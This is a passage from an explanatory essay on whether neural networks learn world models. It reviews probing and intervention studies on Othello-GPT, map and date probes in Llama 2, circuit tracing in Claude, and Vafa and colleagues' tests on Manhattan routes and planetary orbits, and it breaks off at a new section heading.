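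Marcus, who doubts that transition functions are enough for general intelligence, noticed the same weakness in the definition. If "state" is read broadly enough, he says, perhaps any sort of model would count. Zhu gives an example that exploits the freedom to choose any representation. Suppose a network turns every observation into the number 7 and predicts that the next one will also be 7. Its predictions are always right but useless for making decisions. A definition that requires only a representation and accurate predictions within it would count this network as a perfect world model.

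### Two objections

A precise definition of "world model" fixes what would count as evidence, but the experiment can still go either way. For example, whether a linear probe can recover the board from a network's activations doesn't depend on what anyone calls those activations. The choice of definition can still influence the conclusion, particularly when people make it after seeing the results. Those who want to conclude that a network has a world model can adopt Li and colleagues' conditions, while those who want to conclude that it doesn't can insist on a causal simulator.

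Definitions can also be better or worse for a purpose. Li and colleagues write that people often want to know whether a system's good performance will extend to new kinds of cases. For that purpose, a definition is useful to the extent that systems which meet it generalize better, which researchers can test. Someone who wants a robot to plan has a good reason to prefer the transition function, since a map without it can't predict the result of a movement.

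Andreas raises a different difficulty when he says that being a model is a matter of degree. He also finds it plausible that there is no sharp line between a very good model of how words relate and a simulator of the situation they describe. A network that tracks only whether a story has described each beaker as "empty" will often be right about which beakers are empty. If it also tracks "pour", "fill" and "half", it will be right more often, and at some point these heuristics may amount to a model of the beakers.

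Having a world model is a matter of degree, so asking whether a network has one is meaningful but shouldn't require a simple yes or no. Heat is also a matter of degree, and people can measure it. World models are harder to measure because they vary in several ways at once. One network might have an accurate map of every city in Europe but no model of how traffic moves, while another has a crude but workable simulation of traffic in one town. Which of them has more of a world model depends on what the model is for. A network may also combine a partial model with heuristics, so evidence that it uses one isn't evidence that it lacks the other.

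### What a claim has to specify

Anyone who claims or denies that a system has a world model should say which world they mean. For a network trained on chess records, it could be the board, the players' intentions or the habits of people who write down games. Evidence that the network models one of these may reveal little about whether it models the others.

Anyone who claims that a language model has a world model should also say which queries the world model can answer, and how much work the user or the probe has to do to get the answer. In chess, answering "Where is the white queen?" requires a map. "What will the board look like after this capture?" requires at least an orrery, and "What if bishops moved like knights?" requires something close to a simulator.

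A report of a probe's accuracy needs to state whether it is measured per square or per board, because small errors add up over a chessboard, as they do over the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. A probe that gets 95% of the 64 squares right, with independent errors, gets the entire board right only about 4% of the time. Such a probe could still do far better than guessing, which would be good evidence that the network represents something about the board, but a player who relied on the probe's version of the board would soon make an illegal move.

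Finally, they should say whether the system uses the model or merely contains it. Researchers can test this by changing the relevant activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Sutskever's claim that networks learn "more and more aspects of the world" doesn't specify which queries, what level of accuracy or what use he means. Marcus is equally broad when he writes that language models never form proper models of anything, yet he describes the Othello result as the one solid case he has seen for a system that reliably maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity.

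## What has been found inside trained networks

The Othello result that Marcus accepts comes from a small network called Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations. Three of them later wrote the definition of learned and causal world models described above. A board game suits this search because its whole "world" is 64 squares, and a short program can work out what is on each one. With ordinary text, nobody can write down the true state of the world to compare with the network's activations.

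### A network that never received a board

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc placed on the fifth move may therefore have changed colour several times by the fortieth.

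Othello-GPT received only the names of the squares in the order of play, such as "E3, D3, C5". Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and all the weights were random at first, so the network started with no information that C4 is next to B4 or that there were two players. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

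Memorizing complete games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On games it had not seen, that copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. It could have learned either to keep track of the board or to use rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which.

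### Probing for the board

To find out, the researchers used probes:

1. They ran many unfinished games through the network and recorded its activations after each of its eight layers.
2. They calculated the true position for each game.
3. For each square, they trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty.
4. They tested the probes on positions that they had left out of the probes' training.

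A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. These probes did poorly, getting at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, though always guessing "empty" would get 47% wrong. The researchers then tried nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks. The best of these got only 1.7% of squares wrong.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls that this result didn't impress her, because a nonlinear probe may be powerful enough to reconstruct the board from a record of the moves. In the original experiment, the researchers also trained nonlinear probes on an untrained network, whose random weights preserve some information about the moves. Those probes were wrong on about 26% of squares, hardly better than linear probes on the same network, so probes of this size couldn't reconstruct the board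 from just any scrambled record of the game. But training might have produced a tidier record of the moves, from which a probe could calculate the board more easily, so the comparison only partly answers her objection.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed it by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The probes' accuracy rose from 90.9% on the earliest activations they tested to 99.5% on the last.

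The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let v be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when v × t = +1. A linear probe can't multiply v by t and has to use a sum such as av + bt. This sum is a + b or −(a + b) for a black disc, and a − b or −(a − b) for a white one. The two values for each colour average to zero, so a threshold with both black values on one side and both white values on the other would need to have zero on both sides, which is impossible whatever a and b are.

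The same reasoning roughly predicts the accuracy of the first linear probes. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 76%. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with the original labels, they got about 75%.

Detecting empty squares is easy, because a square is empty exactly when its name hasn't appeared in the list of moves. By Li and colleagues' definition, the network therefore hasn't learned that part of the board. It did have to work out who owns each disc.

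A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, and a failed one may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong thing. For example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way", but it only appeared so because they had described it in terms that suit people better than the network.

The improvement from 98.3% to 99.5% per square is also larger than it looks. If errors were independent, the better probes would get all 64 squares right 73% of the time, compared with 33% for the earlier ones.

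### Editing the encoded board

Researchers intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses the encoded board. Suppose the probe for E6 indicates a white disc. The researchers change the activations until it indicates a black one, leave the weights and the list of moves unchanged, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the encoded board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

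Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that they had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original disc from unedited information. They scored each test by counting the legal moves on the edited board that were missing from the network's top predictions, plus any illegal moves that were included. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

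Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a vector to the activations. Each linear probe corresponds to a direction d in activation space, so they replaced the activations x with x + αd, where α sets the size of the change. They also removed discs from the encoded board.

| Change to one square | No edit | Edit with the nonlinear probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
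| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the encoded board affects which moves the network predicts. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and the edits worked even better there, with an average of 0.06 errors. The network can't have memorised which moves follow in those positions. But each edit changed only one square, so the rest of the board still looked much like boards seen in training.

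The network seems to use some shortcuts as well as the encoded board. From about the 30th move onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so cruder cues may be enough. Edits to the board still reduced the average from 1.99 errors to 0.11 in late positions, which suggests that the network uses the board there too.

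The result also doesn't depend on one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board and had very similar internal features.

### A board computed from local rules

None of these experiments shows how the network works out the board. A person would keep a board in mind and update it after each move. In 2024 a group of students in a training programme run by Nanda looked for the network's method and found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron implements roughly this one:

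```
If    A4 was just played
and   B4 is occupied
and   C4 is occupied
then  mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours"
```

The rule is a reasonable guess because the player who chose A4 must have trapped something, and the discs on B4 and C4 are likely candidates, with D4 at the other end of the line. It is now the opponent's turn, so all of these discs count as "yours". If the new disc trapped discs along a diagonal instead, the guess is wrong and other rules have to outweigh it.

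In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the network works like this. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that applies up to four tests to the board and the last move to predict the neuron's activation. In one of the later layers, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

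They also switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a move to H3 legal. Across the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The rules therefore matter for the moves they describe. But in most positions the network still gave the move a fair probability without them, so it must have other ways to find it. Singh and colleagues mention one found by other researchers, a mechanism that carries changes of ownership from one move to the next and doesn't take the form of such rules.

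### Whether heuristics can add up to a model

Mitchell compares a board built from such rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. She accepts that the encoded board is causal and relevant to the task. But she thinks a world model must also be abstract and easy to use, and she doubts that these rules could be adapted to a ten-by-ten board.

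The network's design may explain why it relies on many local rules. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer that updated the board one move at a time would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and this one has eight. It also can't start from its finished board for the previous move, because that board exists only in the later layers, and the early layers for the next move have no access to it. It therefore has to compute each position almost from scratch, with many small calculations in parallel. The circuit that adds numbers in a pocket calculator also consists of many small parts that each follow a local rule, and we don't usually say that it has only heuristics for addition.

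The comparison with a calculator depends on how regular the rules are. In a calculator, the part that adds the tens works like the part that adds the hundreds, so an engineer can describe them together and extend the design to larger numbers. If Othello-GPT used the same rule for every row, shifted by one square, its rules would amount to one general method applied in many places. Mitchell's comparison would be fairer if each row had its own rules and exceptions. The A4 neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, but other neurons might do the same job there. Researchers can settle this by comparing the rules across the board.

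The remaining disagreement is about what "world model" means. Li and colleagues define it by what the network represents and uses, regardless of how it calculates this, so Othello-GPT has a world model by their definition but at most part of one by Mitchell's. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes a position between them. He argues that understanding comes in degrees, and that a network understands something if its internal model compresses real regularities and supports reliable predictions. In his view, networks often meet this standard, but their understanding is "fractured" into pieces that are reliable locally and seldom joined by general principles. This describes the Othello evidence well, although Freeborn sets language models aside for separate treatment because they might understand language without understanding the world it describes.

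### Beakers, places and dates

Researchers have also probed models trained on ordinary text. In one experiment that Andreas describes, a language model read about beakers of coloured liquid and instructions such as pouring one into another and mixing the result. A linear probe correctly identified what each beaker contained about 75% of the time, only modestly better than the 63% achieved by assuming that no beaker ever changes. In text adventure games, the probes identified the state of 95–97% of objects. Andreas suspects that the model mostly stores the latest text about each object along with its implications, which would be a modest kind of world model but more than a record of the words.

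Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for an actual map of the world. They gave Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for people, works and headlines with known dates. The linear probe was a matrix W that minimises

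‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A holds the activations for one place and the same row of Y its latitude and longitude. The second term keeps the weights small, so that the probe is less likely to memorise individual places.

The table shows results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, on names that weren't used to train the probe. R² is the share of the variation in the true coordinates or dates that the probe accounts for. The proximity error is the share of other items that the probe puts closer to an item's correct answer than the item itself. Guessing would give 50%.

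| Names | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error with a whole region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.91 | 7% | 16% |
| US places | 0.86 | 12% | 19% |
| New York City places | 0.36 | 26% | 43% |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 12% | 12% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 11% | 12% |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 18% | 20% |

The last column shows a test of whether the map is in the model or only in the probe. A model might store only which country each place is in, and the probe could then learn from its own training data where the countries are. It would score well by putting every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one whole country (or state, century and so on) at a time out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on it. The probe did worse but still much better than chance, and it usually put the missing country in the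 right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could instead store a hierarchy of larger regions, such as "southern Europe".

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by not training a probe. They project a model's output vectors onto a line or plane and still recover a meaningful order in time and space.

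### Maps from word counts

These maps still face the objection of Li and colleagues that word counts already contain a rough version of them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why. They studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a very simple program assigns to words using only how often each pair occurs close together. Such a program in effect compresses a table with the entries

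M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together and P_i P_j is what it would be by chance. If two words occur together three times as often as chance predicts, M is 1. If they occur together only as often as chance predicts, it is 0.

The researchers assume that, for words such as the months, M depends only on how far apart they are in the year. June and July then have the same value as October and November. It follows mathematically that the main part of the embedding for month number m is

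a × [cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)]

which puts the twelve months on a circle, with January opposite July. Smaller and faster waves add ripples. The same argument turns historical years into a curved line, and it explains why a linear probe can recover the positions of places, by adding up such waves in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

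The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that contained the names of two months. Many other words also vary with the season, as "snow" and "harvest" presumably do, so each month's position can still be recovered from the words used near it.

These results weaken the maps as evidence of sophisticated learning, because a program that only counts pairs of words produces them too, but they don't show that the maps are spurious. Nearby places appear together in text because they are close together in the world, which is what Sutskever means when he calls text a projection of the world. His conclusion doesn't depend on how easy the map was to recover.

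Whether the model uses its map is a separate question. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that track location or date, and they report that basic interventions on these neurons support the view that the model uses them. They claim to have found only ingredients for a causal model of how things in the world affect one another. Researchers could run a stronger test, similar to the Othello edits, by moving a city on the internal map and checking whether the model's answers about distances, neighbouring cities and time zones change together.

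### Tracing calculations in Claude

These maps are static, while reasoning takes several steps. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations. Its units, which they call features, tend to respond to recognisable things, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features activate which others, then tested these links by changing the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

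In one prompt, Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". It had therefore worked out the state first and then used it to find the capital, although it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

The researchers also asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in that word, even though it didn't rhyme. Nagarajan and colleagues had argued that next-token training discourages a model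 from choosing a punchline first, but Claude, which was trained largely on next-token prediction, did something very similar. However, planning a rhyme only requires a model of the coming text, not of the things the text describes.

Arithmetic looked more like the local rules in Othello. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one set of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to determine that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Neither set is a complete method of addition, but together they give exactly 95. Some of the same features were active in quite different contexts, such as a list of references in which the next number was a sum that the text didn't mention. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

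The interventions make these cases much more convincing than a chain of thought would. But the researchers say their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. The cases show that a language model can use intermediate facts and plan ahead, but not how often it does.

### The same picture with different internals

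Even a correct output with an identifiable cause may come from a badly organised network. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reject the common assumption that internal representations improve as networks grow and perform better. Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures. A small network generated each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and the site made slightly altered copies of the networks behind them, which other visitors could develop further. Over many rounds, people produced pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple without having set out to make them.

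The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks of the same layout to draw the same pictures, and the results looked almost identical. To compare the networks' insides, they mapped each neuron's activation at every point in the picture. In the evolved skull network, many neurons showed orderly, symmetrical shapes, and changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture.

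Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent, such as the mouth and the eyes, affect each other. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

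The experiment is a weak basis for that last step. Each trained network had to reproduce one fixed picture, so representing a mouth as something that can open would not have helped. The evolved networks came from long series of different pictures, in which a network that changed in sensible ways would have given visitors more to choose from. The task may therefore explain the difference as much as gradient descent does. A language model has to predict text about millions of faces, with mouths open and closed, so its training should favor representing the parts separately. The Texas example suggests that Claude has some parts that researchers can exchange cleanly. But the A4 rule in Othello-GPT looks like a fragment of a regularity that applies to the whole board, and in Andreas's example about Sundar Pichai, editing one fact failed to change a closely related one.

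If the hypothesis held in large models, they could answer familiar questions perfectly and still adapt poorly. A model that stored one principle in twenty unconnected pieces would have to correct all twenty when the principle changed, and each correction might disturb something unrelated. It would also have trouble making discoveries that require changing one part of an idea while keeping the rest. Tests of ordinary performance might miss these problems. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two networks can agree on the usual data and disagree once someone intervenes. If researchers trained both networks further on a new task that depends on the same principle, the better organised one should need fewer examples.

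## Whether models behave as if they had a world model

A probe can show that a network's activations encode a board or a map, and an intervention can show that the network uses it, but neither shows how consistently the network behaves across the many situations that researchers don't examine. Other experiments compare only the network's outputs, not its activations, with those of a correct model of the same small world.

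A program can do well on the obvious test, counting how often its moves are legal, without any information about the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, regardless of previous moves, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

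### Two conditions on a city block

Vafa and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. A model has recovered such a world if, after every sequence of moves, it allows exactly the continuations that are legal from the resulting state. This leads to two conditions:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model must allow the same continuations after both.
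- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, the model must allow different continuations after them, and the differences must be the right ones.

A single city block with two-way streets is enough to illustrate both. Every trip starts at the northwest corner.

| Corner | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| northwest | East, South |
| northeast | West, South |
| southwest | East, North |
| southeast | West, North |

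"East, South" and "South, East" both end at the southeast corner. A model that allows North after the first trip but not after the second fails the compression condition, even if every turn it allows is legal. "East" ends at the northeast corner and "South" ends at the southwest corner, so a model that allows the same turns after each fails the distinction condition.

A model could confuse two corners and still get the next turn right at both. If the city closes the southern street, for example, North becomes the only legal turn at both southern corners. The confusion would show only at the second turn, because "North, East" is legal from the southwest corner but not from the southeast one. The test therefore looks for the shortest continuations that distinguish two states, however long they are.

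The compression score is in effect the share of tested pairs for which the model allows the same continuations. Distinction has two scores. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's continuations that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces. For example, West and South are legal at the northeast corner but not at the southwest corner. If a model allows only West at the northeast corner and makes no mistakes at the southwest corner, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%.

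### Directions through Manhattan

The researchers applied these tests to transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan, which their data represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated the routes themselves. One training set contained the shortest routes. Another contained the routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the models never received a map.

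The models were very good at finding routes. For pairs of places not in its training data, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location correct with a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
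| random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The low recall in the first two rows is partly a result of the training data. A model trained only on efficient routes doesn't learn to allow legal turns that lead away from the destination, and a good taxi driver wouldn't suggest them either. The training data explains the compression scores less well, because two trips that have reached the same corner on the way to the same destination have the same best continuation.

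Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's directions imply. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To test whether occasional random errors could produce such a map, they took correct routes and changed directions at random, as often as the model got them wrong. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

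Finally, the researchers forced the models to take detours. At each turn, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn with some probability, making sure the destination could still be reached. The table shows how many routes remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest | Shortest with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
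| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects far more than 1% of routes. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 41 tokens, or about 38 turns without the start, destination and end markers. A route of that length has a 68% chance of containing no detours. The model completed almost exactly that share of routes, so a single detour was apparently enough to make it fail most of the time.

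The random-walk model's performance hardly dropped, although the incoherent map came from its directions. A model can therefore have a poor compression score and an impossible map and still reach its destination after most unexpected detours. Its advantage probably comes from the variety of its training routes, which included places an efficient driver would never go. It also had far more training data than the shortest-route model, but the traffic model, which was just as large and was trained on 1.7 billion tokens, did worst of all.

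The same was true in Othello. The network trained on random games met both conditions well and played almost perfectly when the researchers changed its moves. The one trained on championship games failed both conditions and broke down immediately after a forced move, although probes and counts of legal moves had made the two networks look similar. The strong evidence for an encoded board in Othello-GPT came from the network trained on random games, so it may not extend to networks trained only on expert games.

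### Learning from made-up labels

These tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examine how a model learns a new task. How it generalises from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. If the model has learned to represent a world by its states, it should apply what it learns from one sequence to others that lead to the same state.

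Their "inductive bias probe" doesn't read activations, unlike the probes in the Othello experiments. For worlds with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

1. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They train the model further on 100 sequences with these labels.
3. They record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. They go back to the original model and repeat the procedure with new labels, 100 times in all.

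The predictions should respect states, which means that sequences leading to the same state get the same label. They should also distinguish states, so that sequences leading to different states don't always get the same one. The two measures are

R-IB = share of pairs with the same predicted label, among pairs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − (share of pairs with the same predicted label, among pairs in different states)

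On the city block, the label could stand for whether a corner has a café. Suppose that a model makes these predictions after four rounds of training:

| Round | "East, South" (southeast) | "South, East" (southeast) | "East" (northeast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two trips to the southeast corner get the same label in three rounds out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. Pairing the third trip with each of the others over the four rounds gives eight comparisons between different corners. The labels agree in five, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. A model that learned the labels perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 and an average D-IB of 0.5, because two corners get the same random label half the time. A model that always answered "café" would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0.

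The published scores use a different scale, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The test worlds included Othello and a lattice, here a line of up to five positions along which an agent moves left or right or stays put. The researchers also ran the procedure on networks with random weights, to see what pretraining had added. The table gives the scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and updates a memory.

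| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On the lattice, the pretrained transformer chose a legal move every time, but it was much worse than the LSTM at generalising by position. In Othello, pretraining didn't help the transformer respect states and made it worse at distinguishing them.

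Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation. Different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and all five kinds of network they tested were more likely to give two boards the same label if their legal moves matched. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong without changing which moves were legal. Next-move prediction rewards a network for identifying legal moves, and the network had kept enough information about the board to do that.

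The Othello scores probably understate what the networks had learned. All the test positions came from 210 orderings of moves that can lead to one particular board after ten moves, so many of them differed by only a few discs. A network that represented the board square by square would tend to give such similar boards the same label, which would lower its D-IB. Pretraining helped a great deal on more natural tasks. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time about whether Black or White had more discs, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights.

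### Orbits without Newton's law

The best-known part of the 2025 paper concerns planets. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict orbits. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for tides and falling objects:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation.

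Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999) in systems outside its training data. They then ran the inductive bias probe with labels that were simple functions of the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

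They also trained it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the moments as examples. The masses didn't matter in this test, because the researchers had set the strongest force on each planet to 1. The network still did poorly. In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, a program searched for a short formula that fitted the predicted strength of the force. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including

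F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to Newton's law in every sample.

That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. The simulated planets are too light to move their sun noticeably, so an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. The researchers partly compensated by including the force at two moments of each test system in the training examples. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, where the motion should reveal both masses, and got another wrong law. The strange formulas show that the network had not learned to generalise by distance and mass as Newton's law requires. They don't show that it had adopted strange laws of physics, since the search program returns some formula even for predictions that follow no law.

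### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices in the experiment's design. The original transformer's designers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, instead of giving the model positions as numbers. Each token had its own random vector at the start of training, so the vectors for neighbouring intervals were unrelated at first, and the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other.

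The original network learned planets' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in its vectors that matched the true coordinate, and the best one had an R² of about 0.86. When they projected a circular orbit this way, it became four blurred clouds. They argue that a network that can't locate a planet accurately can't calculate its distance from the sun, let alone the force. But they measured only the vectors at the network's input. Since the network predicted positions so well, its later layers may have contained a better map.

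They then trained a new transformer that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The network's own predictions become its input for the next step, so small errors grow, and in early attempts the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target. With the right amount of noise, the new design predicted orbits better than the design with intervals, whatever the amount of training data.

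Even so, it didn't learn forces. Probes found measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width, in the network's activations. The forces appeared clearly only when the researchers restricted the network to the last two positions. The table gives the R² of the best linear probes.

| Past positions available | Measurements of the ellipse | Forces |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
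| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A little physics explains the difference. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

With only two positions, the network can read off everything on the right except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so it has to work out something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. This also makes its long-range predictions more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

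The two groups used different tests, so their results don't contradict each other. Vafa and colleagues used an inductive bias probe, which tests whether a network applies Newton's law when it learns something new. Liu and colleagues tested whether linear probes can find forces in the activations, in a simpler world with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. A network could pass the linear probe test and fail the inductive bias probe.

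Whether the network with 100 positions has a world model depends partly on the definition. Kepler's ellipses are a true and compact description of a planet's path, and much more than a collection of heuristics. But they don't predict what would happen if a second star passed close by.

### Whether the fault lies with scale or with the encoding

In a summary for general readers, the researchers behind *From Kepler to Newton* write that the key is "not providing more data or larger models" but a few simple assumptions. That sounds like evidence against the Bitter Lesson. Their measurements of scale are more mixed, and come from a simpler problem in which small transformers predict a point that swings back and forth along a line. If V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens, the quality of the learned map followed

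1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Ten times as much data cut the unexplained share of the position by a factor of 14. Doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. So learning can repair a bad encoding, at least on a small scale. But if the formula held for 7,000 intervals and 20 billion tokens, the remaining error would be about one part in ten million, whereas the original network for planets had an error of 0.14. The tasks differ, but Liu and colleagues also saw the gains slow in their own larger runs, of up to 100 million tokens. Using fewer intervals helped far more than lengthening each token's vector, which stopped helping beyond about eight numbers.

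These results count against the strong reading of Sutton's argument, that scale makes design unimportant, but not against the weak one. Cutting the coordinates into intervals was a human choice. Ordinary numbers are more general because the network doesn't have to relearn that 3.1 is close to 3.2. Adding noise is also a general method and uses no knowledge of astronomy. The scaling experiment used networks with only two layers, so it provides little evidence about what a much larger network would do with the same encoding.

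Limiting the network to two past positions is different because it builds in a fact about mechanics. The limit led the network to compute forces but made its predictions worse, as Sutton might have expected. The forces could still be worth the lost accuracy if they let the network handle new situations, such as a solar system with two suns. Liu and colleagues suggest that they would, but call this speculation. Researchers could test this by training both networks on single planets and then comparing how many examples each needs to learn the motion of three bodies.

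### A theorem about agents with many goals

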